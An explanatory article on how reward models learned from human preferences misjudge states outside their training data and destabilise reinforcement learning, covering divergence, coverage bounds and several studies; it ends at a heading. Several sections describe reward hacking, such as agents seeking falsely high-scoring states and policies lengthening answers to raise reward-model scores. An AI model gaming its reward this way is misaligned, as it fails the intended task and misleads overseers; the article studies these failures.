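# Learned reward models on states outside their first training data, and how their errors destabilise reinforcement learning

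## Training an agent on a learned reward: the parts and the terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to compute the quality of the result from a robot's sensor readings, though a person can usually tell a good attempt from a bad one. The paper's method is to collect human judgements, train a neural network to predict them, and use the network's predictions as the reward. This method later became a standard part of training chatbots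 under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

That network is the reward model, and the judgement it stands in for is the true reward. Researchers know the true reward exactly only in test environments, such as games where they can hide the score from the agent and look it up afterwards. People label what the agent did early in training, but the agent then learns to reach other states, where the reward model may be badly wrong.

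### States, actions and returns

As an example, suppose the agent is a robot in a room whose floor is a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The door is in one corner, and the robot must reach a marked spot. The shortest route from the door to the spot takes 30 moves. The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's square. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each action a probability in each state, and training changes it. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot arrives or after 50 moves. The true reward is 1 for the move that reaches the spot and 0 for every other move.

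The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, arriving on the thirtieth move is worth 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, and arriving on the fortieth about 0.68, so the direct route is worth more. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite, even if the episode never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

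Episodes have to start somewhere. The initial-state distribution, written ρ₀, gives the probability of starting in each state. If the operator always puts the robot down at the door, all the probability sits on one square; if the operator picks a square at random, it spreads over the whole floor. The probability of any particular path is then a product:

p(path) = ρ₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

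Here π is the policy, and the p terms on the right describe the physics of the room. Averaging over all paths gives the visited distribution, which is how often the policy passes through each state. This distribution changes whenever the policy changes during training, even though the room stays the same.

### Fitting the reward model

The most obvious way to get a reward model is to have people score each state or short stretch of behaviour, then train a network to minimise the sum of (prediction − score)². If the label is just right or wrong, as with an answer to a mathematics problem, the network can output the probability p that the answer is right. The loss is then −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one.

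The alternative is to ask for comparisons. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues a person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better. The reward model assigns a reward to every step, and adding these up gives each clip a total, R_A and R_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two totals into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

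Suppose clip A shows the robot heading for the spot and has a total of 2.0, while clip B shows it circling and has a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the person picked A and 1.70 if the person picked B. If the person picked B, training moves the two totals closer together, and if people keep picking B, it pushes B's total above A's. Elo chess ratings use the same idea, with players in place of clips.

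People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the answer was uniformly random. This would lower the 0.82 to 0.79 and, more importantly, keeps the prediction from approaching certainty however far apart the totals are.

The formula uses only differences in reward between clips, so when the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction. This is harmless if all episodes last equally long, but the robot's episode stops when it arrives. With 0.1 added to every step, wandering about until time runs out earns a discounted return of 3.95, against 3.35 for walking straight to the spot. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed episodes of variable length, though their reason was that an episode that stops when a robot falls over gives the agent information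 about the task that no human supplied.

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To remove human error, they also tested both kinds of label using a program that answered from the true reward. On simulated robots, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better. These results strongly favour comparisons when the scale of the reward makes scores hard to fit. Otherwise, the main reason to use comparisons is that people find them easier.

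Either way the labels are few. The Atari runs used 5,500 comparisons of two clips with 25 steps each, which is at most 275,000 labelled steps in a run of 50 million, or about half a percent. On all other steps, the reward is the network's prediction without a label to check it. Extrapolation error is the error of a fitted network on inputs unlike those it was fitted to. A common way to look for it is to fit several networks, called an ensemble, to the same task and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The coverage ratio measures how far a policy has strayed from the labelled data. It is the largest value, over all states, of how often the policy visits a state divided by how often that state appears in the labelled data. If 1% of the labelled steps lie on some square and the trained robot spends 30% of its time there, the ratio is at least 30. If the robot visits any state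 that has no labels, the ratio is infinite.

### Value estimates and the bootstrapped target

A reward describes one step, so an agent that looked only at immediate rewards would miss how good its position is. When the robot is one square short of the marked spot, for example, it has earned nothing yet, even though it is well placed to earn the reward. A value estimate predicts the total future reward under a given policy, either from a state, V(s), or from a state and an action, Q(s, a). The network that produces value estimates during training is called the critic.

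One way to train a critic is to let the episode finish, add up the discounted rewards that came after state s, and move V(s) towards the total. This Monte Carlo method is sound but slow, and the totals are noisy, because each depends on everything that happened in the rest of the episode. The alternative is to take a single step, from s to s′ with reward r, and use the critic's own estimate for the remainder. The target is

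r + γV(s′)

and the update moves V(s) a fraction η of the way there:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose V(s) is 0.50, the robot moves to a square with V(s′) = 0.80, the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The error is 0.292, and V(s) rises by a tenth of that, to 0.529. If 0.80 was about right, the estimate has improved even though the robot received no reward.

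Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. It passes information backwards along the path. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode, the move towards the goal from the square next to it has a value of 1. After the second, the move from the square before that has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the move from the square before that has 0.81. Errors pass backwards in the same way. If the critic had estimated V(s′) at 3 in the robot example, where no true return exceeds 1, the same update would have raised V(s) from 0.50 to 0.747. With a learned reward, r is also a prediction, so the target contains the outputs of two fitted networks, and either can be wrong.

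### Two meanings of "initial"

In this field, "initial" can refer to the start of an episode or the start of training, and the two are easy to confuse. The initial-state distribution describes where episodes start, throughout training. The first data are the states and labels gathered before the agent has learned much, and the reward model is first fitted to these. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons in the robot tasks, and 500 in the Atari games, from a policy with random weights. In the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn bad behaviour while the rewards were still meaningless.

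The starting states affect the first data because ρ₀ is a factor in the product formula for paths. Before training, π is close to random, so people label the states that a random walk reaches from wherever ρ₀ puts the agent. A random walk of 50 moves typically ends six or seven squares from its start. If every episode begins at the door, the first data cover the corner around the door and almost never include the marked spot, so the reward model has no example of the state that matters. Even a random policy supplies clips from the whole floor, including the spot, if episodes begin all over it.

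Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could place the agent in any state, because in their tasks random states are mostly unreachable and good behaviour is a small part of what is possible. They kept collecting labels as the policy changed because they had found that early labels alone were not enough.

### Three failures called divergence

People say a training run "diverged" to describe any of three failures, each with its own causes and its own test.

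Value divergence is growth of the value estimates without bound. It stems from bootstrapping, in which the critic is trained toward a target that its own updates keep changing, and it can happen even when the reward is correct. Murphy describes a classic example with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. The critic could represent this exactly, yet its weights grow without bound when the data come from a different policy than the one under evaluation. One can test for divergence by comparing the estimates with the largest possible return. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so any estimate above 100 is wrong.

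Policy collapse is a lasting loss of good behaviour during training, as when a robot that used to reach the spot now spins by the door. An oversized update or a bug can cause it, with or without value divergence. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, has no critic, so a collapse there cannot come from runaway value estimates. One detects a collapse by repeatedly running the policy on the same tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) recommends a largely unchanging set of tests for language models. It treats a drop of 10 to 20 points on tests whose scores training rarely changes as a sign that something is badly broken.

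The return gap is the difference between the return that the reward model predicts and the return under the true reward. Suppose the reward model has had no labels from the far wall and gives 0.2 for every step on a polished patch of floor there. A robot that walks ten squares to the patch and stays for the other forty moves has a predicted return of about 6 and a true return of 0. The critic may be perfectly accurate about the predicted rewards, and the policy is steady and scores well under the reward model, so neither of the other two tests would reveal that the reward model is at fault. Measuring the gap requires the true reward or, outside test environments, fresh human judgements or some other independent measure of quality. Lambert describes the usual course in language models, where the reward model's score keeps climbing while actual quality peaks and then declines.

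Different failures can have overlapping symptoms. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the signs of optimising too hard against a reward model, but someone who saw only the text might well call it a collapse. The failures still need to be distinguished because improving the critic does not fix a bad reward model.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all the terms used for the robot also apply here.

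| Term | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The square where the robot is put down | The prompt |
| Initial-state distribution | How often each square is used as a start | The mix of prompts used in training |
| State | The current square | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A move to a neighbouring square | The next token |
| Next state | Decided by the physics of the room | The old text with the token added |
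| Episode | One walk | One complete response |
| Reward | 1 on arrival | Usually one score for the whole response |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | Usually 1 |

Lambert also describes a coarser view, in which the whole response counts as a single action and there are no later states. This is enough for methods without a critic, but a critic that assigns a value to each position in the text needs the token-level view. Rewards are not discounted because the reward model scores the response as a whole, so there is no reason to give some tokens less weight than others. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again for models that act over many steps, calling tools or running code.

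The robot begins with random moves, but a language model can already write when reinforcement learning starts, so most of the first responses that people compare are competent. Those responses still come from the model as it was before this training. The visited distribution will shift during training even if developers keep the mix of prompts fixed, because the policy generates every token after the prompt.

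## Why a reward model fitted to early data misjudges new states

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The true reward for each step in cell x is x/5 up to cell 5, and −1 in cells 6 to 9, where the floor is slippery. Early in training the robot wanders near its start, so people label only cells 0 to 4. The labels are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the line x/5 fits them perfectly.

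| Cell | Labelled | True reward | Predicted reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | No | −1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 9 | No | −1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

More labels from the first five cells would only confirm the reward model's fit. An agent trained on this model walks to cell 9 and stays there, where the predicted reward is 1.8 per step but the true reward is −1. It could have received a true reward of 1 per step by staying in cell 5.

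The failure starts with labels that do not determine the reward of the far cells. The fitted function then predicts high rewards for those cells, and the agent goes where the predicted reward is highest.

### What the labels leave open

Infinitely many functions agree with the five labels. One continues the line, another drops to −1 after cell 5, and another jumps to 50 at cell 7. A million more labels from cells 0 to 4 would not help choose between them.

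*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even with unlimited data of a given kind, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between paths. Potential shaping, a long-known example, can make rewards look completely different while leaving the best policy the same. It assigns every state an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an endless path the additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

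Skalse and colleagues therefore consider an ambiguity harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome. If a locked door stood between cells 4 and 5, every candidate function would send the robot to cell 4, so their disagreement about the far cells would not matter. Without the door, the three functions above send the robot to cells 9, 5 and 7.

### How a network fills the gap

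A network outputs a number for every input and computes it the same way whether or not the input is familiar. That number depends on how the network is built.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost piece continues beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as they leave the training data. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the data, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that the slope settles to a constant for extremely wide networks with two layers.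 Such a network can therefore be right far from its data only if the true function is nearly straight there.

To extrapolate even a linear function well, a network needs training data that determine the slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions and found that they extrapolated well when the training inputs lay on all sides of the origin, but much worse when one feature never varied or some features were always negative. They compare this to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. A reward model has the same problem when two features always occur together in the first data, because the labels don't determine which one the reward depends on.

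A network's errors outside its training data also depend on its type of unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks to x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. A ReLU network that continues past x = 3 with a slope of 6 predicts about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, flatten out in only one direction. A network usually contains units that flatten in each direction, so the GELU network's predictions kept growing on both sides. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

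Rocha and colleagues name two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must include every place where the function bends. When they fitted a ReLU network to |x| on an interval containing the bend at zero, it extrapolated with almost no error. A ReLU network could also represent the corridor's true reward, but the data stop at cell 4, before the reward drops between cells 5 and 6. Similarly, a network fitted to three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth function will not reproduce the other forty-seven, though it could represent all fifty.

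For images and text, however, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that guess is the average label. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a small classifier could tell it from the training data. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, predictions were closer to the constant on more unfamiliar test sets. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions the trained weights respond to, so the signal fades from layer to layer and the network's biases, which do not depend on the input, determine the output.

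In the corridor the average label is 0.4. A network that fell back on this average at cell 9 would be wrong by 1.4 instead of 2.8, and the agent would have no reason to go there, since the predicted reward at cell 4 is 0.8. Kang and colleagues deliberately used this tendency in a task where a model predicts the reward of each possible answer: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a model that falls back on averages will abstain when the input is strange enough. However, this fallback is cautious only if the average label is low. If the labels came mostly from excellent states, the model would predict a high reward for any strange state, including terrible ones.

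The two findings apply to different kinds of network. According to Rocha and colleagues, a network continues its last slope if it has few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation layers (which keep the signals inside a network within a fixed range). High-dimensional inputs and normalisation push it towards predicting a constant. Reward models for small simulated robots are closer to the first kind, and those for language models are closer to the second. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an extreme one. That is fair for a person inspecting the predictions, but the slope is worse when an agent maximises them, because the predicted reward has no upper limit. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that if a reward model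 continues linearly, its estimated reward goes to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs.

### Why the agent ends up where the error is favourable

A network's outputs tend to return towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, but Kang and colleagues found exceptions. One is adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network. This exception matters for reinforcement learning because training is also a search for inputs that score highly.

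Such a search can do damage even if the predictions are not too high on average. Suppose a hundred unlabelled states are all truly worth 0, and the reward model's predictions for them scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average error is zero, but the highest of the hundred predictions will be about 0.75. If the best labelled state is worth 0.7, an agent that can reach any state will choose a worthless one instead. With a thousand such states, the highest prediction rises to about 0.97, so a stronger search makes the problem worse even if the reward model stays the same.

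*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats reward hacking as a form of distribution shift. In reward hacking, a policy earns high predicted reward while failing at the intended task. Optimisation concentrates the policy's responses in regions where the labels only weakly constrain the reward model. A typical result is a policy that writes longer and longer answers because length correlated with quality in the labelled data.

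Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari experiments by Ibarz and others, who froze the best of their fully trained reward models and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The return according to the reward model kept rising while the actual game score plummeted. A game-playing agent can only give the reward model images that it reaches by playing. A language model has more freedom because the reward model scores the text it writes directly.

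Errors are harder to notice when the reward model scores a good state too low, because the agent avoids that state and nobody sees it to correct the score. Leike and colleagues therefore say a reward model must be accurate off-policy, on states the agent has never visited. This accuracy should encourage the agent to try good paths it does not yet know and to avoid bad ones without trying them first. If people can only label what has already happened, a robot must break something before anyone can mark that as bad. Leike and colleagues consider the shift to new states more serious for the reward model than for the policy, since further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward is intact. They knew of no principled solution.

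### How a small average error becomes a large one

The coverage ratio puts a limit on the damage. Let d(s) be the share of the labelled data in state s, v(s) the share of its time that the policy spends there, and e(s) the size of the reward model's error. Then

average error under the policy = Σ v(s) e(s) = Σ [v(s)/d(s)] × d(s) e(s) ≤ C × Σ d(s) e(s)

The last sum is the average error on the labelled data. The inequality comes from replacing every ratio v(s)/d(s) with the largest one, the coverage ratio C. So the average error under the policy is at most C times the average error on the labelled data.

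Now suppose that 0.1% of the labelled data comes from cell 9, but these few labels barely affect the fit. The model is wrong by 2.8 there and right everywhere else in the data, so its average error on the data is only 0.001 × 2.8 = 0.0028. A policy that stays in cell 9 visits it 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.0028 = 2.8, which is exactly the model's error under this policy. In the original corridor, with no labels beyond cell 4, the ratio of the policy's visits to the data's frequency is infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

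Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a similar bound for language models. They take the root mean square of the ratios over the labelled data, instead of the largest ratio, and multiply it by the root mean square error on the same data. In the example these are √(0.001 × 1,000²) = 31.6 and √(0.001 × 2.8²) = 0.0885, and the product is again 2.8. The first factor never exceeds the square root of C, but squaring the errors gives rare large ones more weight, so neither bound is always tighter.

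The coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors. The prompt factor compares the prompts in use with the prompts that people labelled. The policy factor compares the trained policy's responses with the labelled responses, for the prompt where they differ most. Suppose coding prompts make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 50% of those in use. The prompt factor is then √(0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56²) = 1.67. Suppose also that, for the prompt where responses differ most, a style of answer that made up 1% of the labelled responses now makes up 64%. The policy factor is then √(0.01 × 64² + 0.99 × 0.36²) = 6.4. The product is 10.7, so a root mean square error of 0.05 on the labelled data could become an average error of 0.53 in use, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

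The split is useful because the two factors have different remedies. Developers control the prompt factor directly, but the policy factor changes during training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a training recipe for reasoning models, reports remedies for both. Prompts unlike the reward model's data often made training unstable or made it collapse, so the developers drew their prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, for which they had more reliable checks. In early experiments that kept the mathematics prompts, the score on a mathematics competition benchmark fell by 2%. For the policy factor, they found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, were more robust to unfamiliar responses.

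Neither bound can predict the error in a real training run. The bound of Tang and colleagues requires the reward model's error against the true reward, which preference labels do not normally reveal. The ratios also become very large for long texts. If a policy makes each of 500 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 39 billion times more likely. The bounds do show that a low error on the labelled data guarantees very little once the policy has changed.

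### New agents trained on frozen rewards

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is an early controlled study of the problem. It compares two agents. The sampler learns alongside the reward model, which is trained on comparisons between clips of the sampler's behaviour. The relearner starts from random weights and learns from the finished reward model, which is now frozen. If the reward model has captured the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler under the true reward. A program supplied all the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward, so the results do not depend on the quirks of human judges.

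The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. Every reward model was trained on 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, collected over 50 rounds. The experimenters varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

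Samplers that trained longer earned higher returns, but their relearners earned lower ones. McKinney and colleagues looked for the reason in the comparison data. When samplers trained for 8 million steps, the clips overwhelmingly showed good running, while at 1 million steps they ranged from poor to good. Relearners start out flailing, and the reward models from the longest runs had few labels covering the progression from flailing to running. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the study did not test whether putting the poor clips back would help the relearners recover.

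When the sampler improves quickly, the data contains few labels for the early states, where every new agent must begin. The reward model may still work well for that sampler, which has already moved past those states. But a relearner, a new agent trained from scratch on the same reward model, has to get through them with almost no guidance.

The second experiment used a closed grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a gap two cells wide divided it into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. Each reward model received 2,500 comparisons, and the experimenters repeated the procedure with 20 random seeds. For these relearners, they computed a near-optimal policy directly from the frozen reward instead of training by trial and error. With a single network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much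 worse, with a return close to zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so comparing them alone would not have revealed the difference.

The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the outside room had few labels, and the single networks gave some of its cells falsely high rewards. These errors were haphazard partly because of the form of the input. The network received one number per cell, 1 for the current cell and 0 for all others. If a cell never appears in the labelled data, its input is always 0 during fitting, so fitting never adjusts the weights attached to it. The prediction for that cell therefore depends on weights still at their random starting values.

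Averaging the predictions of several networks works well against errors like these. If five networks err independently, each with the standard deviation of 0.3 from the earlier example, their average has a standard deviation of 0.13, and the highest of a hundred false rewards falls from about 0.75 to 0.34. Averaging would not help in the corridor, because all five networks would extrapolate the same line.

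Longer sampler training did not noticeably hurt the relearners in the tabular setting, where the algorithm stores a separate value for every cell instead of using a network for the values. McKinney and colleagues tested this on a 10 by 10 grid with a reward in one corner. After 400,000 steps, however, the reward models began to move away from the true reward according to EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions while ignoring scale and potential shaping. The suggested explanation is that in such a small world the sampler either finds the best policy, in which case the relearner does too, or explores too little and never learns the reward, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

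The evidence for the effect of longer sampler training comes from one environment, whose true reward is almost linear in the inputs. The Atari case from Leike and colleagues shows that frozen reward models also fail in harder tasks, though possibly for other reasons. McKinney and colleagues caution that training the sampler less and using averaged networks might not help at a larger scale.

### Wrong rewards that still train good policies

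Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied an agent that moves around a small picture of a grid. The grid has one goal block, in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. They fitted a reward model to the true rewards of an expert's moves and then measured which pixels influenced its output. The pattern suggested that the model instead gave 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise. This rule matches the true rewards on the expert's moves because the block vanishes from the picture when the agent covers it.

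The researchers confirmed this suspicion by testing the reward model on hand-made images. When they deleted the block, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, the output was close to 0 even while the agent covered the first. With many blocks in view, the output was strongly negative.

Michaud and colleagues then used this reward model in a world with a goal block in both corners. All its outputs were wrong, at about 0 for reaching a block and slightly below 0 otherwise. Policies trained on them still earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a block had the highest output. They also imagined an object that removes all goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the reward model would go straight to this object and earn a true return of 0. Nobody ran that experiment,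 but the outcome follows from the rule the model had learned.

Learned rewards reduced returns more in their Atari experiments, where policies trained on them in Breakout and Seaquest reached 35% to 58% of the return achieved with the true reward. In Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display, and its predictions became noisy when the experimenters removed it. A policy trained on the noisy predictions still reached a return of 540, compared with 934 for the true reward.

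Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, went further by relying on extrapolation to outperform the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, takes a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best, 12 per game in the Atari experiments. It fits a reward model to comparisons between segments of these demonstrations, then trains an agent on that model with no further labels. With the score display hidden from the reward model, the agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. To check whether the reward model had extrapolated, they also compared its predicted returns with the true returns for play much better than any demonstration.

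| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Predicted returns beyond the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poor |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poor |

In Pong the reward model learned to reward long games more than won ones, and in Hero the agent scored nothing. In Q*bert the reward model also extrapolated badly, but the agent found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which was not in any demonstration and happened to score highly. On simulated robots, the method clearly beat the demonstrations for HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged jumper. For the four-legged Ant, the predictions tracked the true reward less closely, and with one of the two sets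 of demonstrations the agent did worse than the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues attribute their results to the rankings. If we assume only that the demonstrator did well, a reward of zero everywhere fits any set of demonstrations, but a single ranked pair rules it out. The ranked set also includes bad and mediocre play, so the learned reward must depend on something that increases from the worst demonstration to the best.

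*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a model that judges how likely an answer is to be correct, and compared its rewards with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote as it changed during training. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout the run, so the policy never found answers that the judge overrated on average. The run lasted only 100 steps and the policy was a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, so a longer run might still find such answers.

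### What decides whether extrapolation helps

If the true reward in the corridor were x/5 all the way to cell 9, the labels from cells 0 to 4 would be the same, and so would the reward model. Its prediction of 1.8 at cell 9 would be correct, and the agent would do better than anything in its data. No test on the labelled cells can distinguish this corridor from the slippery one. Extrapolation helps if whatever made some labelled states better than others still does so in the states the agent is moving towards. This was the case in Breakout. In Pong, lasting longer was probably a sign of better play among demonstrations that all lost, but it stopped being one when winning became possible.

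Designers can make a reward model more likely to judge new states correctly by choosing inputs and an architecture in which the true pattern is simple. Xu and colleagues found that networks can extrapolate on nonlinear problems if the designer builds the nonlinear step into them. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, found that such choices had large effects on policies, though he did not study reward models. He trained an agent on 16 layouts of a small grid and tested it on layouts with the goal in new places, of which it solved 28%. When he redrew the grid so that the agent was always at the centre, it solved 90%, and when he also built in rotation and mirror symmetry, it solved all of them. This approach works only if the designer knows the right pattern.

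When the trend no longer holds, the harm depends on whether the errors change which reachable behaviour looks best. The goal-block model got nearly every value wrong but still put them in the right order. The corridor model is right in six cells out of ten, but it wrongly ranks cell 9 first.

The agent must also sample the responses that a reward model misjudges before those errors can affect training. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, in which the agent samples responses and makes those with above-average reward more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for a simple class of policies with a single prompt. In the simplest case, the push on a response is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A response with a probability of one in a million and a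 reward 1 above the average gets a push of 0.000001. One with a probability of 0.3 and a reward 0.1 above the average gets 0.03, or 30,000 times as much. The paper proves that errors on responses that are improbable enough at the start barely affect the result. But the probability that counts as low enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee weakens as training continues.

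Some reward model errors help training. How strongly training changes a response's probability depends on how probable the response already is, so a common but mediocre response can keep a rare excellent one from becoming likely for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score, the true reward can rise faster than it would under the correct scores.

This also helps to explain why reward errors did so much harm in the two-room experiment. The relearners did not have to find a false reward by exploring, because the experimenters computed the policy from the rewards of all the cells at once. An agent that learns by sampling may miss an isolated false peak for a long time if everything around it scores low. In the corridor, low scores don't keep the agent away, because the learned reward rises by 0.2 with each cell on the way to cell 9.

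## Choosing the starting states, and why good ones are hard to define

Before anyone can label an agent's behaviour, someone has to choose the state it starts from. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, chose the starting states by hand. Their learner shows an expert two short runs that start from the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. The shared start keeps the comparison fair, because if one run began with a bicycle upright and the other with it already tipping over, the expert would be judging the starts more than the riding.

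Wilson and colleagues remark that such queries have no natural distribution. Someone training a photo classifier can sample from the photos people take, but there is no ready supply of paired bicycle rides from different positions. Wilson and colleagues therefore assume a distribution of candidate starting states that should be feasible and potentially relevant to good behaviour. They say the designer can either use knowledge of the task to exclude unimportant states, such as those in which the bicycle has crashed, or set limits on each coordinate of the state and sample uniformly within them.

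The bicycle's state has four coordinates: the angle of lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast each is changing. The bicycle counts as fallen when it leans more than 12 degrees. Most combinations of the four lead to a spiral that no policy can correct. Good and bad riding look almost alike from those states, so the expert's choice between them would give little information. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the bicycle only near balance, where bad riding soon shows. Queries drawn at random from these starts worked about as well as queries the learner selected for their usefulness.

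Selection mattered more in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. Matching 50 selected queries took more than 500 random ones, because random pairs of policies often behaved almost identically. But the selected queries also drew their starting states from the hand-made distribution, so selecting queries does not remove the need for such a distribution. A program with access to a good policy gave all the answers, so the experiments did not test how well human raters would do.

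### Why random states fail in large spaces

Christiano and colleagues adopted the short clips but not the hand-made starting states, because in their high-dimensional tasks randomly chosen states can't be reached and good behaviour occupies only a small part of the state space.

Suppose that half the range of each coordinate is feasible, independently of the others. With the bicycle's four coordinates, one random state in 16 is feasible, and a program can discard the rest. With 20 coordinates, the fraction is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A simulator that checks a thousand states per second would need about 17 minutes to find one feasible state and about four months to find 10,000.

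Most of those 10,000 would still be useless, because good behaviour uses only a small part of the feasible space. If good behaviour keeps each coordinate within a tenth of its range, one random state in 10²⁰ qualifies. Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes the coordinates are independent. Fingers that hold a cup must touch its surface, and drawing finger positions uniformly at random almost never puts them exactly there.

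Christiano and colleagues therefore cut their clips from whatever states the agent had reached, so the two clips in a comparison usually begin in different states. They acknowledge that this makes a person's choice harder to interpret, because a rater may prefer a clip that began in a better position. In principle the reward model can account for this, since it scores the states in a clip and not the skill of the policy, and in their experiments the method worked with raters who knew nothing about the algorithm. However, the labels cover only states the agent has visited.

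### Starting states matter even when the reward is correct

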